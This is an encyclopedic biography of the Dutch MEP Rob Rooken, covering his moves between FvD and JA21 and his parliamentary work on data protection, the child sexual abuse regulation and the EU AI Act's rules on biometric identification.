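# Rob Rooken, Dutch Member of the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024

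## From internet business to Parliament, and from party to party

Rob Rooken is a Dutch internet entrepreneur who sat in the European Parliament from 2 July 2019 to 15 July 2024. He entered it for Forum voor Democratie (FvD), a right-wing Eurosceptic party. He moved to the conservative party JA21 in December 2020 and left it in August 2023.

Rooken kept his seat and stayed in the same political group, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), through both changes of party. The Parliament's rules allow both because of how Dutch politicians get their seats there.

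### How the seats work

The Netherlands is a single constituency in European elections. Each party submits a ranked list of candidates, and voters choose one candidate from any list. A party wins seats roughly in proportion to the combined vote for its candidates. The seats go to candidates in list order, unless someone lower down has enough personal votes to move ahead. A candidate in third place therefore depends far more on the party's total than on personal votes. When a member of the European Parliament (MEP) gives up a seat mid-term, it passes to the next available person on the same list.

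Under EU electoral law, MEPs vote as individuals, and no one may give them binding instructions. An MEP who leaves a party or is expelled from it keeps the seat.

Membership of a political group in the European Parliament is separate from membership of a national party. A group brings together MEPs with similar views from several countries, and members get committee places, speaking time and legislation to negotiate mostly through their groups. National parties usually join as a delegation, but each MEP belongs individually, and one who breaks with the party at home can stay if the group agrees. EU Monitor's *R.J. (Rob) Rooken*, a short profile taken from the Dutch site Parlement.com, accordingly describes him as an independent member aligned with the ECR. The profile dates this status from 2 July 2019, when he took his seat, but he became an independent only four years later.

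### XOIP and Tiscali

Before entering politics, Rooken worked as a web designer and founded an IT company called XOIP. Tiscali, an Italian internet provider then active in the Netherlands, bought the company in 2001. Rooken later bought it back.

The date of the buy-back is uncertain, but a competition case gives some indication. In October 2006 the Dutch telephone company KPN notified the authorities that it wanted to take over Tiscali's Dutch business. According to the Nederlandse Mededingingsautoriteit's decision, *KPN Telecom*, Tiscali B.V. would move its assets and debts into a new company and sell that company to KPN, but keep its stakes in four subsidiaries. One of these was XOIP B.V., and according to a footnote none of the four carried on any business by then.

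So five years after the sale, the legal entity still belonged to Tiscali and was inactive. If Rooken bought back the company itself, he did so after the autumn of 2006. He may instead have bought only the name or the customers, in which case he could have done so earlier and left Tiscali with an empty B.V. (a Dutch private limited company).

Rooken kept his own business when he went into politics. His declaration of interests as a new MEP, filed in July 2019, lists him as a director of Rob Rooken BV. It also lists two party positions, one as secretary of FvD and the other at the Renaissance Institute, the party's think tank, which runs lectures and summer and winter schools for young supporters.

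### Secretary of a new party

FvD began in 2015 as a Eurosceptic think tank and registered as a party in September 2016. Its first executive board consisted of Thierry Baudet as chairman, Henk Otten as treasurer and Rooken as secretary, according to *Is the (Mass) Party Really Over?* by the political scientist Léonie de Jonge (2021).

That was a powerful position on paper, because the party statutes let the board direct all the party's activities, choose its own members and nominate every candidate for election. Ordinary members could remove a board member only by a two-thirds majority at a meeting attended by two thirds of all members. De Jonge estimated that this would later have required about 30,000 people to attend.

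In practice Rooken seems to have had much less influence. De Jonge relies on Chris Aalberts, who chronicled the party from its beginnings and held that Rooken only maintained the website. Aalberts described Baudet as the public face and Otten as the organiser. Baudet, Otten, Otten's right-hand man Jeroen de Vries and the lawyer Theo Hiddema made the real decisions and called themselves the "cockpit". Rooken did not belong to this group, which toured the country in a leased Jaguar and apparently settled party business in the car.

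The website may have mattered more at FvD than it would have at another party. Otten once described FvD as a media company with a political branch, and in 2017 the party spent 77% of its budget on campaigning and recruiting members, including about €240,000 on social media advertising. De Jonge traces that strategy to Otten, and nobody credits Rooken with it.

The board's first public fight came in February 2018, when it expelled several internal critics. Rooken presumably shared responsibility as a board member, though De Jonge attributes the decision to the board as a whole.

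Rooken appears by name in the next dispute, which broke out in the spring of 2019. In March, FvD had won nearly 15% of the vote in the provincial elections. Three weeks later, several of Baudet's confidants joined the board, and one of them, Paul Frentrop, took charge of developing the organisation, which had been Otten's responsibility. Otten responded in an interview with the newspaper NRC, complaining that Baudet was pulling the party too far to the right. He also aired disagreements over Europe and the hotline FvD had opened for reports of left-wing indoctrination.

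DutchNews.nl's *Power, personalities and money dominate Forum voor Democratie soap opera* (2019) describes how Otten left the leadership within a week of the interview. He resigned as treasurer on the Monday, and on the Wednesday Baudet announced that Otten would also stop working for the party in the lower house. NRC then reported that Otten had paid himself about €30,000 for overtime without consulting the rest of the board. Otten replied that he was owed the money but had repaid it to avoid discussion, and he left the board on Thursday 25 April. On Twitter he accused "my co-founders" Baudet and Rooken of character assassination for reasons of their own. FvD expelled him in July over allegations of fraud.

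Otten's message is the best available evidence of where Rooken stood in 2019, though Otten had just lost when he wrote it. He places Rooken on Baudet's side and calls him a co-founder, which is hard to reconcile with the description of Rooken as a webmaster. He does not say what Rooken had done to him.

### Two elections in one week

The European election followed on 23 May 2019. Forum voor Democratie's (FvD) draft programme, *Een Europa van Natiestaten* ("A Europe of nation states", 2019), opened with the claim that the party was pro-Europe and therefore against the EU. It favoured cooperation between sovereign countries and rejected "ever closer union". It called for the Netherlands to regain control of its immigration policy, stop paying for southern Europe, and end European micromanagement and needless rules. Rooken campaigned on that platform, so his later support for the EU's law on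 artificial intelligence is somewhat surprising.

Derk Jan Eppink led the FvD list, with Rob Roos second and Rooken third. The party took nearly 11% of the vote, well below its March result, and won three seats, the last of which went to Rooken.

Days later he was a candidate again, this time for the Dutch Senate. The 570 members of the provincial councils elect the 75 senators, so FvD's success in March had already largely determined how many seats it would win. Rooken stood seventh on the party's list and did not enter the Senate. His position gave him a chance of a seat, since DutchNews.nl had expected in April that FvD would win thirteen, and it won twelve. But EU law has barred MEPs from sitting in a national parliament since 2004, so he could not have held both seats, and it is probably misleading to call his candidacy a defeat.

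### The split of 2020

FvD began to decline soon after. Its support in opinion polls fell from about 14% in July 2019 to about 8% in September, following Otten's expulsion. In 2020 Baudet, who had at first called for stricter lockdowns, allied himself with the protests against them and voiced support for conspiracy theories about Covid-19. In April 2020 the magazine HP/De Tijd reported that members of the party's youth wing were sharing authoritarian, fascist and antisemitic ideas.

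The crisis lasted two weeks, and de Jonge reconstructs most of it. On 21 November 2020 the Amsterdam newspaper Het Parool published evidence of antisemitic, homophobic and racist messages on the youth wing's internal channels, including its WhatsApp groups. With a general election due in March 2021, the party's more moderate figures wanted drastic measures, such as dissolving the youth wing. Baudet refused. He gave up his place as lead candidate, apparently to relieve the pressure, and then reversed that decision.

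Baudet's fellow board members now declared his party membership at an end. He responded by seizing the party's social media accounts, where he announced a "binding referendum" among the members on his future as leader. The party statutes did not provide for such a vote, and de Jonge calls the way he ran it completely opaque. Several elected representatives and election candidates resigned in protest. On 4 December FvD announced that about 37,000 members had voted and 76% of them had backed Baudet.

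The result left his opponents unable to take over the party, and some of them started another. Joost Eerdmans and Annabel Nanninga founded JA21 on 18 December 2020. The name stands for Juiste Antwoord 2021, "the right answer", and J and A are also the founders' initials. Parliament's register lists Rooken under JA21 from 20 December. Some biographies include a short period as an independent before that, which the register does not show. Both could be right, because anyone who left FvD during the crisis could not have joined JA21 until the 18th.

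Rooken's part in this is hard to establish. He was still party secretary in July 2019, and if he still held the post in November 2020, he belonged to the board that turned on Baudet. De Jonge does not name the members who did so, and no published account gives Rooken's reasons for leaving. The founders of the party he then joined complained that Baudet had failed to deal with antisemitism in the youth wing. Rooken may well have shared that complaint, but this is a guess. He had, however, changed sides. In April 2019 Otten had named him as Baudet's accomplice, and twenty months later he joined a party whose founders had walked out on Baudet.

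Eppink and Roos made the same move, so JA21 had three MEPs before it had contested an election. All three remained in the ECR. When Eppink left for the Dutch lower house in the spring of 2021, Michiel Hoogeveen took over his seat. He came from the FvD's 2019 list, as the rules required, but sat for JA21.

### The open letter of August 2023

JA21 won three seats in the lower house in March 2021 and presented itself as a more responsible party than FvD. At first this worked well enough that Prime Minister Mark Rutte looked like a possible coalition partner. But members began to complain that the party was undemocratic and lacked a clear profile, and at one party congress they clashed openly with the leadership over these complaints.

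The break came over Nanninga's bid for a seat in the lower house in the November 2023 general election, which followed the fall of the Dutch government in July. She had won a Senate seat only on 30 May, chaired JA21's group there and also sat on the Amsterdam city council. On the last weekend of August, Roos, Rooken and four members of provincial assemblies left the party and published an open letter. According to DutchNews.nl's *Right-wing party JA21 hit by walkout as election campaign begins* (2023), the six accused Nanninga of running a "personal jobs treadmill" and criticised the party's structure as undemocratic and its culture as unhealthy. They argued that JA21, which had made its name by attacking the conduct of politicians in The Hague, could not do so credibly while it had the same faults.

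Sources differ on when Nanninga announced her candidacy. DutchNews.nl, writing on 28 August, dated the announcement to the week before, but NL Times' *D66 MP Sjoerdsma latest to announce departure; JA21's Nanninga running for MP* (2023) had reported it on 7 August. *Van JA21 naar NEE23*, by the columnist Paul Verburgt (2023), probably explains why the six did not leave when she first put herself forward. They said that an interview with Nanninga had prompted their decision, and its publication on the party's own website made plain that Eerdmans, the party leader, supported her.

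JA21's board gave a different account. It said the party had taken in former FvD politicians on the understanding that they would follow its course, which was "based on science". It also said the party had asked a number of dissidents to leave the year before, and that these politicians had now left voluntarily. Nanninga compared the departures to the moulting that every organisation occasionally goes through. Eerdmans said on television that it was good the men were finally going, and attributed their letter to resentment and thwarted ambition, which Roos and his allies immediately denied.

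Verburgt was hostile to JA21 and thought it was finished, but his objection to the board's version is fair. Roos and Rooken had never hidden their opinions, and the board had done remarkably little to remove dissidents it had wanted out for a year. Verburgt takes the phrase about science to mean that JA21 wanted no conspiracy believers in the style of Baudet. Nicki Pouw-Verweij, a doctor who sat for JA21 in the lower house, publicly sided with Roos and harshly criticised the board's idea of science as a set of irrefutable facts. Both accounts can be true. There may have been an old quarrel about the party's direction, perhaps over Covid-19, which Nanninga's candidacy brought to a head. The only evidence of Rooken's motives is a letter he signed about jobs and party democracy.

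He was not the only one to leave. Pouw-Verweij and Eppink had already announced that they would not stand again in the November election. Verburgt complimented them on at least serving out their terms, but this was premature. The Tweede Kamer's *Mededelingen* (2023) record the speaker's announcement in September that both had left their group and joined that of BBB, the farmers' party. Within weeks JA21 had lost two of its three MEPs and two of its three members of the lower house. Only Eerdmans remained in the lower house, and in November the party won a single seat.

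### The last year

Roos and Rooken kept their seats in Parliament as independents, leaving Hoogeveen as JA21's only MEP. All three continued to sit with the ECR. Verburgt thought that a respectable conservative-liberal party should not belong to that group, which he regarded as far right and controlled by the Polish party PiS. However, the group did not feature in the reported exchanges between the six and the JA21 leadership.

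Rooken spent his last ten and a half months as an MEP without a party. He did not stand in the European election of June 2024, in which neither FvD nor JA21 won a seat, and his term ended on 15 July.

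## Committee seats, amendments and speeches

The European Parliament does most of its legislative work in standing committees, each responsible for a policy area. After the European Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide what they want to change and then negotiate a common text. An MEP has the best chance of changing the wording in committee, before Parliament has fixed its negotiating position.

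The political groups divide committee seats according to their size, which limited what the ECR could achieve by voting. The ECR Group's *Vademecum* (2023), its member directory, listed 66 of the Parliament's 705 MEPs that November. Full committee members can always vote. Substitutes can speak and table amendments but, according to the encyclopedia article *Committees of the European Parliament*, vote only in place of an absent full member from the same group.

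The committee in charge of a proposal appoints a rapporteur, who drafts its report and manages the proposal until the vote. Each of the other political groups can name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the proposal for the group and negotiates compromise wording with the rapporteur. This gives a small group a place in the talks that its votes alone would not secure. Substitute committee members can also be shadow rapporteurs. Other committees may contribute an opinion, with their own rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs.

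### Rooken's assignments

| Body | Role | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Environment committee (ENVI) | Full member | July 2019 to June 2022 |
| Industry committee (ITRE) | Substitute | Whole term |
| Civil liberties committee (LIBE) | Substitute | From February 2020 |
| Culture committee (CULT) | Substitute | From September 2022 |
| Special committee on foreign interference | Member | March 2022 to August 2023 |
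| Delegation for relations with China | Member | Whole term |

After June 2022 Rooken was not a full member of any standing committee. The special committee was temporary and did not handle legislation, and the delegation maintained contacts with China. He still remained a shadow rapporteur, most notably on the AI Act in LIBE, where he was a substitute.

### What the numbers count

Rooken's recorded work over the five years consists of 644 amendments, 19 plenary speeches, 36 written questions, and the role of shadow rapporteur on 8 reports and 7 opinions. The Commission or the Council must reply to written questions, but the questions do not change the law.

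The amendment total is the largest of these figures and probably the least informative. MEPs sign one another's amendments, and each signatory gets credit for the whole text. For example, Rooken and Cristian Terheş, a Romanian member of the ECR, are both credited with several of the same amendments on the regulation against child sexual abuse, according to *93 Amendments of Cristian TERHEŞ related to 2022/0155(COD)* on Parltrack, an independent database of parliamentary records. The total also does not show who drafted an amendment or whether the committee adopted it.

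MEPs also table competing versions of the same change. Parltrack's *100 Amendments of Rob ROOKEN related to 2022/0155(COD)* includes one amendment that deletes a requirement for messaging services to verify users' ages and another that keeps the paragraph but makes the measures voluntary. Tabling both could provide a fallback or support two colleagues' ideas, but they count as two amendments. Nearly thirty of the hundred do little more than insert the words "number independent" before "interpersonal communications services", so that the rules would cover messaging apps and webmail but not ordinary phone calls and text messages.

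Those hundred amendments were the most he signed on any single file. He also signed 71 on the European Climate Law and 46 on the European Health Data Space, and together these three files account for a third of his total. Another 29 concerned the AI Act.

Judging by the titles in Parltrack's *19 Plenary speeches of Rob ROOKEN*, eight of his speeches concerned migration or borders, including three in 2023 on rescuing migrants at sea. He spoke once in 2019 and then not again until January 2021.

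He also tabled individual motions, which an MEP can do without a group's backing. Such a motion does not proceed unless a committee takes it up. Parltrack's *13 Individual motions of Rob ROOKEN* lists proposals on putting the Antifa movement on the EU terrorist list, on Donald Trump and the Nobel Peace Prize, on denying illegal immigrants the right to asylum, and on abolishing the European Green Deal.

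### The environment programme

The Green Deal is the Commission's plan to make the EU climate-neutral by 2050, meaning it would emit no more greenhouse gas than it removes. The Climate Law made that target binding. Rooken's approach to the subject is clearest in a lesser-known file from the same period, the 8th Environment Action Programme, which set the EU's environmental objectives up to 2030.

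The Commission's draft committed the programme to speeding up the transition to a climate-neutral, resource-efficient and circular economy, and endorsed the objectives of the Green Deal. Parltrack's *14 Amendments of Rob ROOKEN related to 2020/0300(COD)* records that in March 2021 Rooken proposed replacing all of this with a single aim, "to make a cleaner economy possible". His amendment would have kept the programme but given it an aim that almost any policy could satisfy.

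The Commission intended the programme as a common basis for measuring progress towards the EU's climate and environmental goals. The main argument against him was that it could not serve this purpose for a goal removed from its text. Parliament and the Council adopted the programme in 2022 with climate neutrality still among its aims.

Rooken made a similar cut to the Commission's proposal for a fund for companies hit by the pandemic. The Commission wanted the fund to follow EU priorities such as the Green Deal. His version, in Parltrack's *2 Amendments of Rob ROOKEN related to 2020/0106(COD)*, stated that the fund was not meant to steer national economies in another direction and should concentrate on recovery and jobs. His amendments on the EU's biodiversity strategy, in Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Rob ROOKEN related to 2020/2273(INI)*, were milder. The draft supported the target of farming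 a quarter of agricultural land organically, but he wanted Parliament to "take note" of the target and point out that organic farming needs more land. He also asked that the criteria for strictly protected areas allow for local differences.

### The COVID certificate

From 2020, much of Rooken's work concerned who may collect and inspect personal data. An early case was the EU Digital COVID Certificate, which let travellers prove in any member state that they had been vaccinated against Covid-19, had recovered from it or had tested negative. Parliament approved the original law in June 2021 by 546 votes to 93, with 51 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The law was due to expire after a year, and in 2022 Rooken was shadow rapporteur on the Commission's proposal to extend it.

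Members had already made these arguments in a plenary debate in April 2021 (European Parliament, 2021). Supporters argued that a common certificate would restore free movement after a year of border rules that changed from week to week. Tineke Strik, a Dutch Green, said that it would hold minimal data and that nobody could use it to track people. Nicolaus Fest, a German member of the right-wing Identity and Democracy group, called the certificate a ration coupon for fundamental rights and complained that the Commission would not explain where or for how long it would store the data.

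Rooken spoke in that debate and later tabled a motion on the certificate, but the motion's title does not show what he asked for. His membership of the ECR group also gives little indication, because its members held different views. The group's spokesman, Nicola Procaccini, supported the certificate as an emergency measure that would let people travel without having to be vaccinated, while his Polish colleague Anna Zalewska thought it did not guarantee that personal data would be protected. The EU extended the scheme by a year and let it lapse on 30 June 2023.

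### Scanning private messages

Rooken's views on the regulation against child sexual abuse are much better documented. The Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have required companies that host content or carry messages to assess how abusers might misuse their services and to try to prevent this. If a significant risk remained, a court or an independent authority could issue a detection order. The company would then have to search its service for known abuse images, new ones or attempts to solicit children, and report what it found to a new EU Centre.

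The dispute was mainly about encrypted messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. To carry out a detection order, a company that uses it would have to weaken the encryption or inspect messages on the user's phone before the phone encrypts them, which is called client-side scanning.

Rooken wanted Parliament to reject the proposal and tabled two amendments to that effect. Most of his other amendments would have restricted the law if Parliament went ahead with it. Detection orders could have targeted only people suspected of a crime, and each order would have had to specify the person or group and the grounds for suspicion. A new article would have prevented anyone from using the regulation to justify client-side scanning or any other way of bypassing end-to-end encryption. One amendment would have required companies to suspend and challenge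 an order if they believed it would inevitably undermine their users' security.

He also wanted to replace the EU Centre with an intergovernmental "Joint Centre", which could gain new powers only if the member states agreed unanimously. These changes would not have made messages more private, but they fitted the preference for cooperation between sovereign countries in the programme he stood on in 2019.

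Hilde Vautmans, a Belgian liberal, wanted the opposite on encryption. In Parltrack's *65 Amendments of Hilde VAUTMANS related to 2022/0155(COD)*, she cited the severity of the crimes and the renewed harm to victims when images of them circulate, and concluded that the duties to detect and report should extend to encrypted services. The Commission had also argued that police often cannot investigate without information from companies, a point Rooken's amendments left largely unanswered. If authorities need a suspect before they can order a search, they miss cases in which the search would have identified one.

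Opposition to the proposal also came from the left. Clare Daly, an Irish member of The Left group, tabled an identical rejection, listed as amendment 278 in Parltrack's *289 Amendments of Clare DALY related to 2022/0155(COD)*. Rooken's two are 277 and 279.

Rather than reject the proposal, LIBE adopted a report by the Spanish Christian Democrat Javier Zarzalejos in November 2023. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online*, the report kept detection orders but limited them to individuals or groups under reasonable suspicion and excluded end-to-end encrypted communications. Rooken therefore lost on the principle but got most of what he wanted on scanning. Many other MEPs had asked for the same thing, and there is no sign that his amendments in particular changed the outcome.

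The law was still unfinished when his term ended. In March 2026 Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending interim rules that had allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Kerry Smith, head of the child-protection charity Internet Watch Foundation, called the result a catastrophic setback, the Greek newspaper To Vima reported. In July Parliament backed a narrower exemption that again excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026).

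### Health records

Rooken took a similar position on the European Health Data Space. The Commission wanted to let patients and doctors open electronic health records across the EU. It also wanted to allow health data to be used for research, policymaking and product development, which the proposal called secondary use.

Parltrack's *Activities of Rob ROOKEN related to 2022/0140(COD)* shows him trying to shrink the second part in particular. He proposed removing genetic data from it, along with data on people's insurance, occupation, education and lifestyle. He also proposed removing access to pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces the patient's name, and links with systems outside the EU. One amendment removed algorithm training from the permitted purposes, while another kept it in altered form. Patients would gain the right to close their records to researchers and companies as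 well as to doctors, and no one could get a permit to use the data unless patients had been given the chance to opt out.

By the plenary debate of 12 December 2023, he opposed the whole scheme. He recalled that the Dutch Senate had voted in 2010 to halt a national electronic patient file, and said that the Netherlands now exchanged records only with the patient's consent (verbatim record, European Parliament, 2023). He argued that government IT projects often went wrong, and more often the further the government was from the people. He also said that a single leak in one member state could expose the data of a few hundred million people.

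By then, Parliament's draft contained an opt-out from secondary use. The rapporteur, Tomislav Sokol, a Croatian Christian Democrat, pointed out that the Commission had offered none. He rejected a consent-based system because the remaining data would not represent the population and would be of little use for developing medicines. Andreas Glück, a German liberal who still worked as a doctor, said he had to repeat examinations on patients injured while skiing in Italy because he could not see what had been done there.

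These were good arguments for sharing data, but they did not answer Rooken's objection, because an opt-out from research does not protect a record from a leak in the network that connects hospitals. He was somewhat isolated within his group, since his colleague Beata Kempa praised the compromise on companies' use of medical data. The regulation was published on 5 March 2025, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2022/0140/COD COM (2022) 197*.

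### Europol

His position on Europol, the EU's police agency, is harder to reconcile with this. In December 2020 the Commission proposed expanding Europol's cooperation with private companies and giving it a legal basis for handling very large datasets (Cîrlig, 2021, *Strengthening Europol’s mandate*). National police forces were sending Europol whole investigative files, which could include data on people with no known link to a crime. The existing rules limited whose data Europol could process, and the proposal allowed exceptions when Europol could not otherwise analyse a file.

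Rooken left the exceptions in place but changed one verb in the relevant article, so that Europol would have to "conclude", rather than "assess", that it could not do the analysis without the data. In his other changes, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Rob ROOKEN related to 2020/0349(COD)*, he required Europol to respect national law when it took part in investigations, asked it to publish more of its evaluations and risk assessments, and reminded it of the presumption of innocence. He also added a passage on terrorists entering from outside the EU and the need for better border control.

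Critics thought the exceptions went much too far. In January 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor had ordered Europol to delete data it held unlawfully, and campaigners quoted by EUbusiness objected that the new law would retroactively legalise the practice. Parliament nevertheless approved the law by 480 votes to 143. The ECR voted 51 to 3 in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Strengthening Europol’s mandate*, but the group totals do not show how Rooken voted.

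Rooken wanted to require individual suspicion before anyone could search private messages, but accepted that Europol might analyse data about people who were not under suspicion. One argument for the distinction is that the police data came from particular investigations under national law, whereas detection orders could have led companies to search the messages of everyone using a service. But the people in the police data also had a privacy interest, and his amendments offered them little beyond a reminder of the presumption of innocence. He was more consistent in favouring national control. He put national law first in the Europol file, wanted a national veto over the child protection centre's powers, and compared the Dutch system of medical records favourably with the European one.

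## His part in the EU AI Act

Police surveillance came up again in the AI Act. Rooken had accepted wider data powers for Europol, but this time he asked for an EU-wide ban, and he supported the Act, a large new EU law containing most of the ban he wanted.

### How the law works

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It mainly regulates uses of AI, and the obligations rise with the risk. Most systems, such as spam filters, are subject to no new obligations. With some others, such as chatbots, users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and policing count as high-risk. Their makers must check the training data, keep technical documentation and make sure that a person can oversee the system.

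The Act also bans a short list of practices. The Commission's list covered harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and police use of live remote biometric identification in public spaces.

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. Live identification takes place as people pass the camera, and retrospective identification uses recordings. The Commission proposed three exceptions to the ban on live use. Police could use it to search for victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life; or to find people suspected of listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority would normally have to approve each use in advance, and each member state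 could decide whether to allow these exceptions. The Commission classed retrospective identification as high-risk but did not propose to ban it.

Parliament gave the proposal jointly to LIBE and the internal market committee, IMCO. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The ECR had a shadow rapporteur in each committee, Rooken in LIBE and Kosma Złotowski, a Polish MEP, in IMCO.

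### Rooken's amendments

MEPs tabled about 3,300 amendments, of which 29 count towards Rooken's total. Parltrack's *Activities of Rob ROOKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 27 of them, and nearly all would have made the law stricter.

Fourteen of the amendments concerned the banned practices, and half of those dealt with remote biometric identification. One removed "real-time" from the ban, so that it would cover recordings too, and extended it to selling such systems as well as using them. Three deleted the exceptions. The other three deleted the proportionality test, the requirement for prior approval and the member states' right to opt in. Deleting the approval requirement would not have loosened the ban, because without exceptions a judge would have had nothing to approve.

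Deleting the national opt-in is harder to reconcile with his usual preference for national control, because he wanted the EU to decide what police in every member state could do.

He also proposed banning emotion recognition, police use of private biometric databases, and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their bodily traits. The Commission's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covered age and disability, and Rooken proposed adding race, sex, health, social and economic status and political opinion, among others. He proposed widening the ban on social scoring by removing the condition that the system must judge people's "trustworthiness" over a period of time. Another of his changes would have narrowed that ban by requiring the unfavourable treatment to affect people's fundamental rights.

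Another three amendments required the companies that make high-risk systems and the organisations that use them to assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights. The most detailed one listed eight things for users to examine before switching a system on, including the risk to groups that already face discrimination and the steps that would reduce the harm. He also wanted people to be able to complain, sue collectively and refuse a decision that significantly affected them if a high-risk system had made it alone. One of these amendments began "Create a comprehensive remedies framework", which reads like an instruction to a legal drafter rather than the text of a law.

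The remaining amendments mostly concerned definitions and the high-risk list. He proposed adding biometric categorisation to that list, presumably as a fallback in case his proposed ban on it failed. His new definition of AI might have narrowed the law slightly, since it covered only systems that pursue a "complex goal". Parltrack prints deleted and inserted words together, so it is unclear what he wanted to do with the exemption for military AI. None of the 27 amendments would have eased the burden on companies, and the impact assessments would have added to it.

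Rooken tabled at least eight of these amendments alone, according to the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), but two of them exactly matched other members' amendments. Jorge Buxadé of the Spanish party Vox and a group of social democrats each tabled the same definition of remote biometric identification. Four members of The Left tabled the same wider definition of a serious incident, which included damage to mental health and wellbeing. Opponents who table identical wording have often taken it from an outside draft, perhaps by a campaign group, but the list does not show where this wording came from.

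Złotowski and other ECR members tabled separate amendments to at least four of the same provisions, so the group's two shadow rapporteurs were evidently not working from a common text.

The negotiators then wrote compromise texts to replace most of the individual amendments, and all eight of Rooken's would lapse if the committees adopted the compromises. Parliament's version did include impact assessments, a right to a legal remedy and collective action. But social democrats, Greens and members of The Left had also pressed for stronger rights, so these additions cannot be credited to Rooken.

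### Two shadow rapporteurs

The committees voted on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) record 83 votes in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions. Among the ECR members, Rooken, Złotowski and Jadwiga Wiśniewska voted in favour, the Slovak Eugen Jurzyca voted against and the Italian Vincenzo Sofo abstained.

Afterwards Rooken said that people were probably underestimating how much AI would affect their lives, and that Parliament had "made an effort to protect the fundamental rights of EU citizens". According to the ECR Group's *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics*, his colleague Złotowski was particularly pleased with the help for small and medium-sized firms and with the regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies can test a product before they market it. Złotowski also thought AI could raise productivity enough to make a shorter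 working week realistic.

In the plenary debate a month later, Złotowski said the group mainly wanted to balance new administrative duties for companies, especially smaller European technology firms, against the protection of consumers and citizens. He wanted the rules as soon as possible, and he too asked for public authorities to make their use of algorithms understandable. The two men differed mainly in emphasis, though Rooken's impact assessments would have created some of the paperwork that Złotowski wanted to limit.

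Złotowski and the group made the argument about burdens on business. Rooken did not call the Act overregulation in his plenary speech or either of his press statements.

### The speech of 13 June 2023

Rooken spoke in Dutch when Parliament debated the text the day before its plenary vote. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), he warned that a tidal wave was coming towards Europe, which could not turn the water back but could build a dike. He said AI would probably be the greatest revolution of the century and would completely change people's way of life. He also said he always looked critically at EU legislation and usually opposed it, but supported this proposal because it protected people's rights.

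Other members on the right also accepted the need for a law. Alessandro Panza of Italy's League, who sat with the Identity and Democracy group, said that he had never held back from criticising the Commission but that it had taken the right path here. Carlo Fidanza, an Italian member of the ECR, conceded that the EU had perhaps gone too far too soon, but he still wanted a law.

Rooken disagreed with Panza about biometric identification. Panza urged Parliament not to be afraid of using AI against terrorism, while Rooken opposed identifying people in public spaces, whether live or afterwards. He argued that exceptions always lead to more exceptions, starting with terrorists, missing children and serious crime, then extending to other suspects, until step by step everyone is under the surveillance of an AI system.

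Rooken was imprecise when he said that the Commission and the Council wanted to allow retrospective identification "by exception". The exceptions for terrorists and missing children applied to the ban on live identification, and the Commission had never proposed banning retrospective identification.

Cornelia Ernst, a German member of The Left, demanded the same ban, covering both live and later use, in almost the same words. She had voted against the text in committee, but Rooken had voted for it.

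### The case for exceptions

The European People's Party (EPP), the Christian Democratic group and the largest in Parliament, pushed hardest for exceptions. It had already secured an exception for retrospective identification with court approval, according to Agence Europe, and it surprised the other groups by tabling exceptions for live use as well. In the debate, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, accused the EPP's Andreas Schwab of stabbing his own group's negotiators in the back. Schwab, also German, answered that nobody could be surprised, because the EPP had asked for a separate vote on the same question in committee.

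Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch Christian Democrat, had argued for exceptions before Rooken spoke. He said that of the abducted children who die, 76% do so within three hours of disappearing. He argued that Parliament should therefore discuss how AI could protect people, as well as the need for protection from it. Schwab added that countries with a history of terrorism had concerns that others should respect. Javier Zarzalejos, the Spanish rapporteur on child abuse material, complained that opponents kept bringing up China to end the discussion. He said that the EPP was proposing specific exceptions under the European rule of law and that nobody was talking about China or Russia.

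Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters, but not that live facial recognition finds missing children, and none of the three men cited a case in which it had. Their argument about control was better, because several EPP members wanted a court to approve each use, and a government would have to change the law in public to add new offences. Rooken gave no example of a democracy in which narrow exceptions had spread.

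However, the exceptions were wider than Schwab suggested. He mentioned only two, for missing children and terrorism. Geoffroy Didier, a French member of the same group, listed a third, for suspects of offences punishable by at least three years in prison, which was also in the Commission's proposal. Rooken warned that the police would move on from terrorists to other suspects, and the draft already allowed much of this.

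Even with court approval, a live system has to check the face of everyone who walks past to find one person. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Pirate Party who sat with the Greens, pointed out that courts are looking for thousands of people at any given time. If each of those people could justify a search, the cameras might never be switched off.

Rooken's argument is much weaker for recordings. Police who search footage of a robbery for one face do not need to watch a whole city, and a judge can limit the search to a particular place and time. Searching recordings can still do harm by revealing weeks of a person's movements. But a complete ban would leave some crimes unsolved, and Rooken did not discuss this.

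### Stricter than Parliament

Rooken was stricter than the Parliament text he supported. That text banned all live identification in public spaces, but it allowed police to run recordings through recognition software. They could do so only if a judge had approved it beforehand, a condition that Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote* reported in the committee version. The search also had to concern a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

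| Position | Live identification by police | Identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Ban with three exceptions | High-risk, with no ban |
| Rooken's amendments | Complete ban | Complete ban |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Complete ban | Only with a judge's approval, for a serious crime |
| Final law, 2024 | Ban with three exceptions | High-risk, usually with official approval |

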